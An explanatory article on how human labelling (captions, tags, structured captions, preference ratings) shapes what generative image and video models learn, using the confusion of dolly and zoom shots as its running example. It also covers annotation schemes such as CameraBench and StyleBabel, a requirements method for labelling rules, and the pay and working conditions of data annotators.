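# How human labelling shapes what generative models learn

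## What a label is and how a generative model uses it

Generative models are computer programs that produce new images, video, sound or text after training on a large collection of existing examples. People have added labels to many of those examples, such as one-word tags, captions, written answers to questions, or ratings. The people who produce labels, usually for pay, are called annotators. Labels matter because they are the main link between what a user types and what the model returns.

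Labelling is older than generative AI. In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began hiring workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework, to name what pictures showed. More than 49,000 of them labelled the 3.2 million images that formed the basis of the ImageNet dataset. Programs trained on ImageNet learned to name what a picture shows, and bad labels teach such programs to give wrong names. A text-to-image model produces a picture from words, so bad labels teach it to produce the wrong picture even when the user chooses the right words.

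### Learning from pairs of example and label

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a deep generative model as a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data such as images or audio, so that it can generate new examples resembling the data it was trained on. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) illustrates this with pictures of horses. No single picture is the best possible horse, but some arrangements of pixels are far more plausible as horse pictures than others. The model gives each picture x a probability p(x). Training adjusts the network's parameters until p(x) is close to the distribution behind the training examples, and the model then generates a picture by drawing a sample from p(x).

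Such a model returns a horse, but the user can't choose which one. A conditional generative model adds that control by learning p(x|c), the probability of x given a condition c, usually a text prompt. If the prompt is "a brown horse galloping down a snowy hillside", the model should sample only from pictures that fit. Video works the same way, though the condition may also be a reference image or an editing instruction.

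A network learns p(x|c) from pairs, each made up of a clip xᵢ and its caption cᵢ. Training usually maximises the average of log p(xᵢ|cᵢ) over all pairs, which makes the real clips as probable as possible given their captions. Lai and colleagues show that, without captions or other conditions, this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data, so training pushes the model to cover all its examples. With pairs, the model has to cover every kind of clip that carries a given label, including clips given that label by mistake.

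Most current video generators work toward this aim indirectly, through a method called diffusion. The training software adds random noise to a compressed version of a clip. The network receives the noisy clip and its caption, and predicts the noise or some equivalent quantity. The software compares the prediction with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next clip. A caption helps whenever it contains information that the noise has hidden. If the word "horse" regularly accompanies clips of horses, it improves the network's guess about what the noise hides, and the parameters come to associate the word with the animal. To make a new clip from a user's prompt, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step.

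The pairs contain no definition of "horse". They contain clips with the word attached and clips without it. (Most systems do read the prompt through a text encoder, a separate network with its own earlier training, so a word can bring in associations from elsewhere.)

### Condition, target and judgement

Developers train these models in stages. Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, uses broad, noisy material, mostly from the web, to give the network a general ability to produce pictures, movement or sentences. Post-training follows, with less material of better quality. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a change of objective, from modelling a broad distribution to refining particular behaviour. For video, *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) lists three kinds of training besides pre-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the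 model learns from selected examples for a particular task; reward-based training, in which an evaluation of the model's outputs guides changes to the model; and distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model to generate more efficiently. Labels enter directly in pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training, and their role depends on their place in p(x|c).

A label can serve as the condition on which a model generates its output. Captions and tags do this from pre-training onwards. *VidaForge* (2026), a set of tools for preparing video pre-training data, uses a vision-language model, which takes in video and writes text, to record the camera's movement, steadiness and zoom in each clip. A further request to such a model turns the record and the clip's frames into captions at four levels of detail, with an instruction to express the camera information naturally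 and not to copy the raw labels. No person looks at each clip, but people still defined the categories, which come from CameraBench, a dataset that Lin, Cen and colleagues (2025) built with cinematographers in *Towards Understanding Camera Motions in Any Video*. For the anime video generator in *AniMatrix* (2026), the developers gathered about 50,000 annotated clips for each property, such as motion style or camera work, and trained a dedicated classifier or descriptor on each set, so that a few tens of thousands of labels can determine the captions on millions of clips.

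A label can also be the target, the x to the left of the bar, in which case the model learns to produce the annotator's text. In the training of chat models, a person writes a good answer to a question, and the model learns to make that answer more probable given the question. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, did the equivalent for a model that describes video. The model drafted a caption, a trained annotator wrote a critique of it, and the model revised the draft until the annotator found it accurate. The corrected caption then became the target. Targets of this kind are used in supervised fine-tuning, early in post-training.

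A label used as a judgement compares or scores outputs. It is neither the condition a model is given nor the output it learns to produce. The most common form is the preference label, which records which of two outputs a rater liked better. Cen and colleagues obtained preference labels as a by-product of correcting captions, since each corrected caption is by construction preferable to the draft it replaced. Developers can use such pairs for direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They can also use them to train a reward model, which predicts raters' scores and can then grade outputs that no person has looked at. Developers usually introduce judgements late, once the model produces outputs worth comparing.

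Targets that annotators supply for one model can help produce the conditions for another. After improving their captioning model with such targets and with judgements, Cen and colleagues used it to write new captions for about 150,000 professional videos. They then fine-tuned the video generator Wan2.2 on these videos, with the new captions as conditions.

### The dolly and the zoom

Filmmakers have two common ways of making a subject look larger in the frame. In a dolly shot, the camera moves forward, traditionally on a wheeled cart. In a zoom, the camera stays still and the lens changes its focal length.

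Moving the camera (a dolly shot) and changing its focal length (a zoom) produce different results, as simple geometry shows. An object of height H at distance Z from the camera produces an image of height fH/Z, where f is the focal length. If an actor stands 4 metres from the camera and a wall is 20 metres away, moving the camera forward 2 metres doubles the height of the actor's image, because the distance has halved, but enlarges the image of the wall by only about 11 per cent (20 divided by 18). Doubling the focal length without moving the camera doubles both. Someone who watches only the actor sees the same thing in both shots, but the background shrinks relative to the actor in the dolly shot and grows at the same rate as the actor in the zoom.

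Hitchcock's "dolly zoom" depends on this difference. The camera moves forward while the lens zooms out, so the actor stays the same size while the background changes. With the numbers above, halving the focal length during the 2-metre move keeps the actor's image the same size and shrinks the wall's to a little over half its original size. An annotator who thinks "dolly" and "zoom" mean the same thing cannot describe this shot.

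Untrained people do confuse dolly and zoom. Lin and colleagues asked about 100 people to identify camera movements in short videos. Half had experience in cinematography, and they beat the others by more than 15 per cent in accuracy. That gap covers all the movements together, so it gives no error rate for dolly against zoom, but the researchers list telling physical movement from lens change among the things non-experts struggle with. They attribute the difficulty to a poor grasp of parallax, the effect that makes near things shift more than far ones. Cen and colleagues found the same confusion when they checked captions from eight widely used video datasets by hand. The confusion can also be present in the list of categories before any annotator starts work. According to Lin and colleagues, AVE, a dataset for AI-assisted video editing, groups dolly and zoom together.

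Suppose annotators label a shot "dolly" whenever the subject grows larger in the frame. Some of the clips with that label will show a moving camera, and others will show a zoom, in which only the focal length changes. Training pushes a video generator to cover both, so a prompt for a dolly shot should sometimes return a zoom. How often this happens depends on the share of wrong labels and on whether the annotators err in the same direction. Raters can also pass on the mistake through their preferences if they think a zoom is a perfectly good dolly shot.

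### What a model can produce, what a user can request, and what comes by default

The generator in this example may still be able to make a dolly shot, because its training clips include real ones. But the labels have damaged the connection between the shot and its name.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) separated the two in a very small experiment, described in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained diffusion models on drawings of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle, a combination absent from the training set. With complete labels, the models drew it. The researchers then masked the word "red" in a growing share of the labels on red triangles, without changing the drawings. As that share rose, the prompt for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and finally red ones, because the models had learned to associate the label "triangle" with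 red. Yet the models could often still draw blue triangles. With half of the labels masked, ordinary prompts failed in three of five training runs even after 2,000 training steps. When the researchers raised the colour value in the prompt beyond its normal range, the models drew the right figure after about 1,000 steps.

Coloured shapes are very different from film, and Park and colleagues only hypothesise that their findings extend to large models. They did find a similar pattern in photographs of celebrities. The training set contained no women in hats, and ordinary prompts never produced any within two million training steps, but directly changing the network's internal activity did.

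Cen and colleagues fine-tuned Wan2.2, a working video generator, on improved captions from a captioning model that had received extra training. In a comparison on 200 samples, this version followed detailed prompts better than one fine-tuned on captions from the same captioning model before that training. Both versions were fine-tuned, which suggests that the gain came from the captions and not simply from more footage. The version with improved captions also gave finer control over the dolly zoom.

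Some video models accept a camera path as a condition, so a user can specify a forward movement without typing "dolly". Errors in how the training data labels camera movements then do not affect the request, provided that the paths in that data are correct.

Most prompts don't mention the camera, and what the model does with it in those cases is its default output. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives examples from image generation, where "a doctor" may regularly come out as a man in a white coat and "a wedding cake" as a tall, white, tiered one. Li and colleagues write that video models without post-training tend to reproduce the "average" web video, which is often blurred or static, and that they produce mostly small movements partly because less motion leaves less room for visible errors. Much of this comes from the mix of material in the training set, but labels also contribute.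 If annotators mention the camera only when it does something striking, captions that omit it will mostly accompany still shots, and the model will learn to produce a still shot when the prompt doesn't mention the camera. Preference labels can then shift the default towards what raters like.

Researchers can measure what a model does by default separately from how well it follows requests. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) does this for stereotypes in the image model Qwen-Image. Its default rate is the share of images that show the stereotyped attribute when the prompt does not mention it, and its success rate is the share that show an attribute when the prompt names it. The same measures would work for camera movement, using how often a model produces a dolly shot without being asked and how often the camera actually moves when the prompt requests one. A model could do badly on the second measure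 even if it had every ability needed to produce the shot.

Cen and colleagues open their paper with Wittgenstein's line "The limits of my language mean the limits of my world". Applied to training data, it becomes the claim that a model can reproduce a named property only as its annotators understood it. The blue triangles are already evidence against this claim if it covers everything a model can produce. It is much more plausible if it covers only what a user can obtain by name, as the word "named" suggests. Even then, the claim would be false if a generator trained on the muddled clips produced a moving camera for the word "dolly" more reliably than its annotators had applied the word. That could happen if correct captions outnumber the wrong ones, or if the text encoder represents the meaning of "dolly" more accurately than the annotators understood it.

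## Choosing and defining the properties to be labelled

Annotators can apply only the labels that a team has defined. The team sets these out in a labelling specification, a written list of the properties to record, with definitions, examples and rules for hard cases. If the list has no entry for a zoom, an annotator who sees the lens zooming cannot record it, and the labels will not distinguish those clips from others for the model.

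Many teams have worked without such a list. Cen and colleagues spent a year writing their own with more than 100 professional video creators. They also looked for detailed annotation policies for the eight video datasets whose captions they had checked. They found none for seven of them, and the makers of the eighth have not published theirs.

### Tags, captions and structured captions

In a clip, the camera might move towards a woman at a table, then turn left to the window she is watching. An annotator with a closed list of tags might record this as "dolly-in" and "pan-left" (in a pan, the camera pivots sideways without moving from its place). Tags are easy to count and compare, and a developer can train a classifier on them. But these two don't show which movement came first or why the camera turned. Some datasets allow only one movement tag per clip, so the annotator would also have to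 leave out either the dolly or the pan.

A free caption can record the order of camera movements and the reason for them: "The camera approaches a woman at a table, then turns to the window she is watching." Another annotator might write "A woman sits alone at dusk", which is just as true but leaves out the camera. Lin and colleagues found that captions alone were an error-prone way to label camera movement. When the camera's movement through space dominates a clip, annotators often forget to mention that it also rotates. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* that content omitted from a caption is never part of the generator's condition, even though it remains in the pixels.

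Structured captions are a compromise in which the captioner fills in a form with named fields, usually in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each field name with a value. Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues (2025), in *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words*, trained the image generator FIBO on captions that all follow one form, which covers up to five objects with their position, size and colour, then the background, lighting, composition, mood, depth of field, camera angle, focal length and artistic style. *Cosmos 3* (2026) uses a similar form, with the stated aim of keeping important details from being left out. In *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), shot size, angle and lens type come from fixed lists, but the captioner describes the camera's movement freely, so the caption for the clip of the woman and the window would keep the order of events.

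Forms also have drawbacks. FIBO's captions average 1,160 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most users will type, so a second model has to expand each short prompt into the full form. One form also doesn't suit every picture, since a bar chart has no focal length. *Wan-Image* (2026) first sorts every image into one of five classes, such as photorealistic images or charts, and each class has its own fields. A captioning model will also usually fill in a required field even when its answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues found their captioning model unreliable on precise geometry and on which way a person's body faces. They added specialist programs for pose and depth, because the generator would otherwise receive those mistakes as explicit conditions.

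### A scheme that no annotator could repair

The video-editing dataset AVE, from *The Anatomy of Video Editing* (2022), contains about 196,000 shots from 5,591 film scenes. It sorts the camera motion in each shot into five classes: locked, handheld, pan/truck, tilt/pedestal and zoom/dolly. Pan/truck and tilt/pedestal have a similar flaw to zoom/dolly, since each combines a rotation of the camera with a movement through space (sideways in a truck shot, up or down in a pedestal shot).

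Two of AVE's definitions also conflict with the names of their classes. AVE defines pan/truck as horizontal movement of a camera "while its base remains in a fixed position", which excludes every truck shot. It defines zoom/dolly as the camera moving forward and backward, which excludes every zoom. An annotator labelling a clear truck shot therefore has to ignore either the class name or its definition.

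Suppose the annotators are expert cinematographers who follow the names and never make a mistake. Let π be the share of dolly shots in the zoom/dolly class. A generator trained on these labels learns

p(x | zoom/dolly) = π p(x | dolly) + (1 − π) p(x | zoom).

If π is 0.7, a request for "zoom/dolly" should return a moving camera about 70% of the time and a zoom otherwise. No other wording within the scheme can change those odds. Better annotators wouldn't help, and more clips would only give a more exact estimate of the same mixture. Careless annotators with separate classes for dolly and zoom would also produce a mixture, but training or replacing them would reduce it. AVE's mixture will remain until someone relabels the clips with separate classes, or until the generator learns the distinction from another source, such as captions.

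A merged class may be harmless in an editing tool that only needs to detect whether the view closes in on something. The risk grows when others reuse the scheme. *From Shots to Stories* (2025), also about video editing, has the same five classes in nearly the same words, but shortens the names to "pan", "tilt" and "zoom". It still defines "zoom" as the camera moving forward and backward. Annotators who followed this definition exactly would all label every dolly shot a zoom, and averaging their answers would not remove this systematic error.

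### How CameraBench separates the movements

Lin and colleagues took three months to develop the labels for CameraBench. About a dozen computer-vision researchers and cinematographers began with professional filmmaking guides, tested draft labels on internet videos, and revised the list when a video didn't fit or when they disagreed. At least five of them labelled each video, and they discussed the labels until they agreed on all of the first 800 or so videos.

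They ended up with about 50 "motion primitives", each a simple component of camera work that is either present or absent. Dolly, pedestal, truck, pan, tilt, roll and zoom are all separate primitives, so a single clip can be both "dolly-in" and "zoom-out", as in Hitchcock's dolly zoom. Another label, "subject-larger", covers shots in which the camera moves or zooms towards a subject it is tracking. An untrained viewer notices the subject getting larger, and the separate label lets an annotator record this without calling it a dolly.

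Even trained people may disagree about the direction of a camera's movement unless they share a frame of reference. When a drone descends with its camera pointing straight at the ground, it moves forward relative to the camera, which makes the shot a dolly-in, but most people would say it moves down, which is its direction relative to the ground. Annotators therefore answer two questionnaires, one for each frame. A third frame, centred on the subject, covers tracking shots. People often say that a camera "follows" a walking toddler when it is moving backward in front of the child.

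In the ground-based frame of reference, "forward" has no obvious meaning for a camera that looks straight down. Lin and colleagues defined it as towards the top of the frame, which they call north. For a camera that looks straight up, forward means towards the bottom. These definitions are arbitrary, but they work because all the annotators use them.

The annotation procedure also defines what a missing label means. Annotators first decide whether the motion is clear and consistent. If it is, they must answer for every primitive, so a clip without a "pan-left" or "pan-right" label counts as "no-pan". If the motion is subtle or conflicting, they answer only where they are confident and mark the rest "I am not sure", and the team leaves those answers out of the dataset. For example, a clip in which the camera moves forward and then back is not labelled "dolly-in", "dolly-out" or "no-dolly".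 This avoids guesses but leaves fewer hard cases for training a model.

Annotators write a caption only after labelling. They can use it to describe a sequence ("The camera first pans left, then right") and explain why the camera moves, for example to reveal a scene. Labelling first means they have already had to consider rotation, which people who only write captions tend to forget.

Models can learn the distinctions from these labels. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned an open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 1,400 of the videos and tested it on others. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks clips that contain a movement above clips that don't, rose from 23.2 to 51.3 for zooming in and from 63.0 to 83.2 for moving forward. The model only recognises movements and doesn't generate them, and it still makes many mistakes. But no model could have learned the difference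 between these two movements from AVE's classes alone.

Three months of work did not remove every error from CameraBench's definitions. The published definition of "no-pedestal", which should mean no vertical movement, describes a camera that doesn't move left or right. A trained annotator will recognise the intended meaning, but a program that takes its instructions from the table may apply the wrong one. *VidaForge* repeats many of CameraBench's definitions almost word for word in its labelling instructions. Its entry for circular movements lists the counterclockwise tag twice and omits the clockwise one.

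### From metadata to generator

Property metadata gives users control only if it reaches the generator in a form they can repeat in a prompt. For *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta pre-trained a video generator on roughly 100 million videos, too many for people to tag. Instead, a classifier predicted one of 16 camera movements, and Meta put the prediction at the front of the caption. Users could then request a movement by typing the same words, but the prefix covered only those 16 movements, one at a time.

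More recent systems often put metadata into structured captions. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether the structure itself helps, using 19 million images from the web. A vision-language model wrote each caption in four numbered parts: subject, setting, aesthetics and camera. The instructions had to request aesthetics and camera separately, or the model ignored one of them. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each of two image generators, one on the captions as written and the other on the same captions with the four parts in random order. They scored the results by asking two other models whether each generated image showed what its caption described, and averaging the probability of "yes".

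| Image generator | Scoring model | Fixed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ | LLaVA | 0.8630 | 0.8563 |
| PixArt-Σ | InstructBLIP | 0.8327 | 0.8303 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | LLaVA | 0.8280 | 0.8120 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | InstructBLIP | 0.8140 | 0.8010 |

The fixed order does better every time, but by 0.016 at most. In shorter runs of 300 steps, the advantage never exceeded 0.003 and was once zero. Both sets of captions contain the same facts, so the experiment measures the value of a consistent order. It doesn't show whether captions should include a camera field.

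Gutflaish and colleagues found a much larger effect when they compared a small model trained on long structured captions with one trained on short captions for the same images. The long-caption model had an FID of 19.01 and the short-caption model 34.04. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, and lower is better. But the long captions contained more information as well as more structure, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

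Chen and colleagues came closer to separating them. They wrote captions for the same images in 15 different designs and trained a separate copy of one generator on each, with the same amount of computing. Three designs stated the same core facts in ordinary prose of increasing length, and the extra length barely changed the training error. Six designs added named fields, first bounding boxes that mark where objects are, then scene context, changeable attributes, depth and relationships, and finally photographic details. Each addition improved the images. On GenEval2, a test of whether images match prompts with several objects and attributes, the score rose from 46.79 with the fewest fields to 57.70 with all of them.

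To measure the information in a caption y about an image I, they used a quantity called grounded perplexity gain:

GPG(y, I) = Σₜ [log p(yₜ | I, y₍<t₎) − log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎)].

The sum runs over the content words of the caption (strictly, over tokens), and a separate vision-language model supplies the probabilities. A word adds to the total if it is easier to predict with the image than without it. After "a bride in white", the word "dress" adds little because it is already predictable from the text, while "trainers" adds a lot if the picture shows them. Across the 15 designs, the generator's final training error fell almost linearly as this measure rose, with a correlation of −0.984. A line fitted to nine of the designs predicted the errors of the other six to within 0.0005 on average. A team that has calibrated the line for its own generator could therefore compare labelling schemes before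 starting another full training run.

Chen and colleagues trained each design only once, and they acknowledge that their fields add content and organisation at the same time. But Merchant and colleagues gained very little from organisation alone, so fields probably help mainly by making the captioner record things it would otherwise leave out. If so, the choice of fields matters much more than the format.

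### Whether a style has a correct label

Artistic style fits these forms badly. FIBO's captioning instructions allow 100 words for a single object but three for the style of the whole picture, although another line in the same instructions allows 50. Cen and colleagues restrict their specification to what an observer can objectively see. That works for a dolly shot, but it is less clear what an observer objectively sees in a picture that looks "painterly".

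For *StyleBabel*, Ruta, Gilbert and colleagues (2022) chose not to define style, since scholars of art don't agree on a definition. They recruited 48 staff and students from art and design schools to describe it in their own words. A computer model had already grouped digital artworks by visual similarity into about 6,500 "moodboards" of 25 images each. Working alone, each participant compared two similar boards and listed their shared and distinguishing attributes. Groups then reviewed the lists, adding, changing or removing tags until nobody wanted further changes. This produced a shared vocabulary, in which "b+w", for example, became "black and white". Crowd workers later removed tags that didn't fit individual images. The dataset covers about 135,000 images and has 3,151 different tags.

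As a check, participants saw five random moodboards and picked the one that a set of tags described. They were right 90 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing, so the tags clearly carry information about how the pictures look. But the participants had helped to create the vocabulary, and the model had already grouped the pictures. The result therefore shows that they understood one another's tags, but not whether the tags were right.

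The best argument that a style can have a correct label is that some style words work like "dolly shot". The name is a convention, but whether it applies to a shot depends on the shot's geometry, so a whole room of experts can get it wrong. "Pointillism" is also a conventional name, yet whether a painter built up a picture from small separate dots is a fact about the picture. Even a unanimous panel would be wrong to say that a Seurat wasn't pointillist. Borderline cases don't refute this, since "tall" has borderline cases too and is still plainly false of some people.

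One argument that style labels are only customary is that nothing could prove every expert wrong about them. If every expert mislabelled a dolly shot, measuring near and far objects in the frame would show the mistake. But "painterly" and "moody" can only be checked against how trained people use the words, so another group of art students might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere without being mistaken about any picture. The StyleBabel sessions also resemble the way a custom forms, with people adjusting their words until they all accept the result.

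Style labels can be wrong even if custom determines what they mean. For example, someone who calls every Japanese woodblock print "anime" is misusing a word whose meaning is already settled. A group of annotators who don't know the style can all make the same mistake, so these errors can be systematic.

What makes a label correct seems to differ from word to word, and it can depend on what the word is supposed to describe. StyleBabel, a dataset of digital artworks, includes a moodboard tagged "pen and ink". If an artist drew such a picture on a tablet, the tag describes how it looks but not how it was made. Ruta and colleagues want labels for the look, and deliberately leave out facts about a work's origin. The look is also all that users can get from a generator, since it doesn't draw with a pen. Some looks have features that anyone can check, such as separate dots or lines without shading,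 and a labelling specification can list them. For other looks, the specification has to name the people whose use of the word determines whether a label is correct.

### Writing the rules as requirements

Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose writing annotation rules the way engineers write requirements, so that someone can check whether the annotators have met them. The customer and the annotation supplier first fill in a "negotiation card" with six fields:

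- the goals of the system and the model
- the conditions in which the system will operate, and what the sample must include
- ethical and legal limits
- tools, list of classes and data format
- quality checks and feedback
- who owns the guidelines and how they change

They then write each rule as a sentence of the form "When …, in …, the annotator shall …". Every rule comes with a reason, an acceptance test, a visual example and a link back to the card. One example is for automatic emergency braking. When a pedestrian is partly hidden, in an urban environment, the annotator shall draw the box around the whole estimated body, including the place where the feet would touch the ground. The reason is that the software predicts the person's path from that point. Without the rule, two careful annotators might draw different boxes, one around only the visible torso and the other around the whole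 person.

A rule for dolly shots could take the same form. If a shot has a visible foreground and background and the subject grows larger in the frame, the annotator shall choose "dolly-in" if near objects grow faster than far ones, and "zoom-in" if everything grows at the same rate. The acceptance test could use clips filmed with known camera movements. A rule for "painterly" would need a different test, probably agreement with a named group of painters or art historians. The link to the card would also have helped with AVE, because someone would have had to state the purpose of the zoom/dolly class.

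The evidence for the method is still thin, because Peng and colleagues have assessed their own method only on paper and have yet to try it in a working annotation project. They compared it with a list of 18 kinds of annotation error from research on car perception systems, and judged that it addresses at least one cause of each. Of the 44 underlying causes on the list, they found that the card addresses 29 and the individual rules 18. They conclude that many labelling errors come from disagreement about the task rather than poor execution. AVE is consistent with this, since its scheme was faulty before any annotator saw a clip.

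## Who labels the data and what it costs

Someone has to apply the labelling specification to every clip. Lin and colleagues labelled the first CameraBench videos themselves, but large developers buy most of their labels from outside companies. The developers' instructions and payments pass through several organisations before they reach an annotator.

### From client to annotator

The client, the company that will train the model, decides what it wants labelled and chooses a supplier. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* mentions data operations managers, employees of AI companies who arrange these contracts for salaries above $300,000 a year. The supplier may be a contractor with its own workforce or a platform that offers tasks to freelancers. The supplier recruits and tests annotators, hands out the work, pays for it and delivers the labels.

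Suppliers can in turn hire workers through staffing firms. The union AWU-CWA, which represents workers at Google's parent company, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. According to their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the respondents worked for 28 suppliers. One of these, GlobalLogic, employs some workers directly and hires others through at least seven staffing firms.

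Two-thirds of the annotators surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers with no tasks available, and only 30 per cent received pay for that time. Most work to an estimated completion time for each task. One worker on Google projects described checking facts all day, with five minutes for each task, and feeling like "a factory worker for knowledge". Another compares two versions of Google's search results side by side and ranks them. On a project like CameraBench, an annotator would watch a clip, answer questions about each camera movement and then write a caption.

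Reviewers check finished tasks and accept, correct or reject them. They don't always know more than the annotator. A business specialist who had worked for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described being marked down by a reviewer with no background in business. Project managers assign the work, pass on changes to the instructions and track speed and accuracy. They also handle appeals, though the same worker said managers often avoided the effort by telling people to raise their average by doing more good work.

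### The market for experts

Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write and rate answers for the early versions of ChatGPT. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), an account of the industry from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that training on such ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because code can be tested by running it. Financial analyses and advertisements cannot be tested this way, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what a good one must contain.

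Katya, a former journalist who asked the reporters not to use her real name, joined one of these projects through the platform Mercor. Several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and then a rubric, a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Katya never learned who the client was or what the project was for. Work stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that the project was over. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later.

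The secrecy can affect the labels as well as the workers. Peng and colleagues' method begins with the purpose of the system because the purpose often determines how to label a hard case, and an annotator who doesn't know it has to guess.

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and is now one of the largest suppliers of experts. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports valuations of $10 billion for Mercor and, in 2025, $25 billion for Surge AI. Mercor's contractors include lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls such platforms labour middlemen and says they also hire investment bankers, journalists and media producers.

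Expert examples can become more expensive as models improve. In *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a linguist told The Information that he used to find three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't do, but found only one or two with GPT-5. If he billed 20 hours a week at $50 an hour, the average cost of a usable task would have risen from about $290 to about $670. Labelling camera movement doesn't have this problem, because a better generator doesn't make a clip take longer to watch.

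### What annotators earn

Pay figures measure different things. Some are earnings that workers report, some are rates that companies advertise, and some are averages that companies publish about their own pay.

The lowest reported pay is for piecework. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task, according to an October 2025 AFP report published in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*. Even at 25 cents, she would have to finish a task every minute to make $15 an hour. Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours, according to the same report. Scale AI told AFP that it makes its pay bands clear and that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without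 records of hours worked.

Respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. Unpaid waiting lowers the effective rate, so someone who also waits three unpaid hours a week makes about $13.60 an hour.

Expert work pays much more. Fortune (2026) found January postings from Mercor ranging from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and Mercor's own website gave an average of $86. By August, the company was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each a day, or an hour and a half of work at $86 an hour. A high hourly rate therefore doesn't guarantee a high income, especially when projects stop as suddenly as Katya's did.

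The choice of platform makes a large difference. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the hourly rates on platforms' public job boards. On 4 December 2026, it compared platforms in ten kinds of work open to people living in the United States. In the typical kind, the highest platform median was 4.35 times the lowest. The widest gap was in law, medicine and finance, where the median advertised rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Narrower fields also show large gaps:

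| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

These are advertised rates, and they don't show how many hours a successful applicant gets. Jobs within one field also differ, since a surgeon and a student nurse could both answer an advertisement for medical knowledge. Some of the gaps in the table may be wider because platforms hire in different places. Even so, a client can't tell from the term "medical expert" what pay the labeller was promised.

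### Unpaid training, unclear scores and lost access

AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited their respondents through social media and workers' networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages describe these 160 people and not data workers in general. The responses are still useful because several of the complaints concern conditions that would lower the quality of labels.

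About a quarter of the respondents received no pay for training time, including 56 per cent of the independent contractors. More than half received nothing for the tests they had to take to qualify for jobs. Only 15 per cent thought their training highly effective, and 20 per cent said that several times a day they were given tasks they weren't trained for. One fact-checker said that instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession, which wasted hundreds of hours of work.

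According to the same report, Google also changed its rules for raters in late 2024. Raters had been encouraged to skip specialised AI answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but the new policy encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. Under a similar policy for camera work, someone who can't tell a dolly from a zoom would judge the lighting and the actors, and the overall rating would then be used to train a video generator.

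Many respondents also didn't know how their employers judged them. Only 14 per cent found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50 per cent called them somewhat unclear and 36 per cent very unclear. Some never learned why a reviewer had rejected a task, so they couldn't avoid repeating the mistake.

Sixty-nine per cent also had to meet average completion times, and more than half of them said these were often too short for accurate work. A worker for the supplier Telus gave the example of having five minutes to check a three-hour YouTube video for rule violations, and said that anyone who took ten would be paid for five. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also describes reduced pay for overtime.

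Workers can be suspended or have their accounts closed. The survey report says that 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended at some point, although it also describes this as "nearly a quarter". Of those suspended, 88 per cent went without pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker was locked out for three months after an automatic notice and returned only because a manager intervened. In March 2024, Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries, according to Mophat Okinyi, writing for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces.

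In response to criticism of its subsidiaries, Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers before they see disturbing material, lets them stop a task at any time, and provides mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. It did not address unclear scoring or short time limits, and it declined to discuss lawsuits in which workers accuse it of failing to pay them or to protect them from traumatic content.

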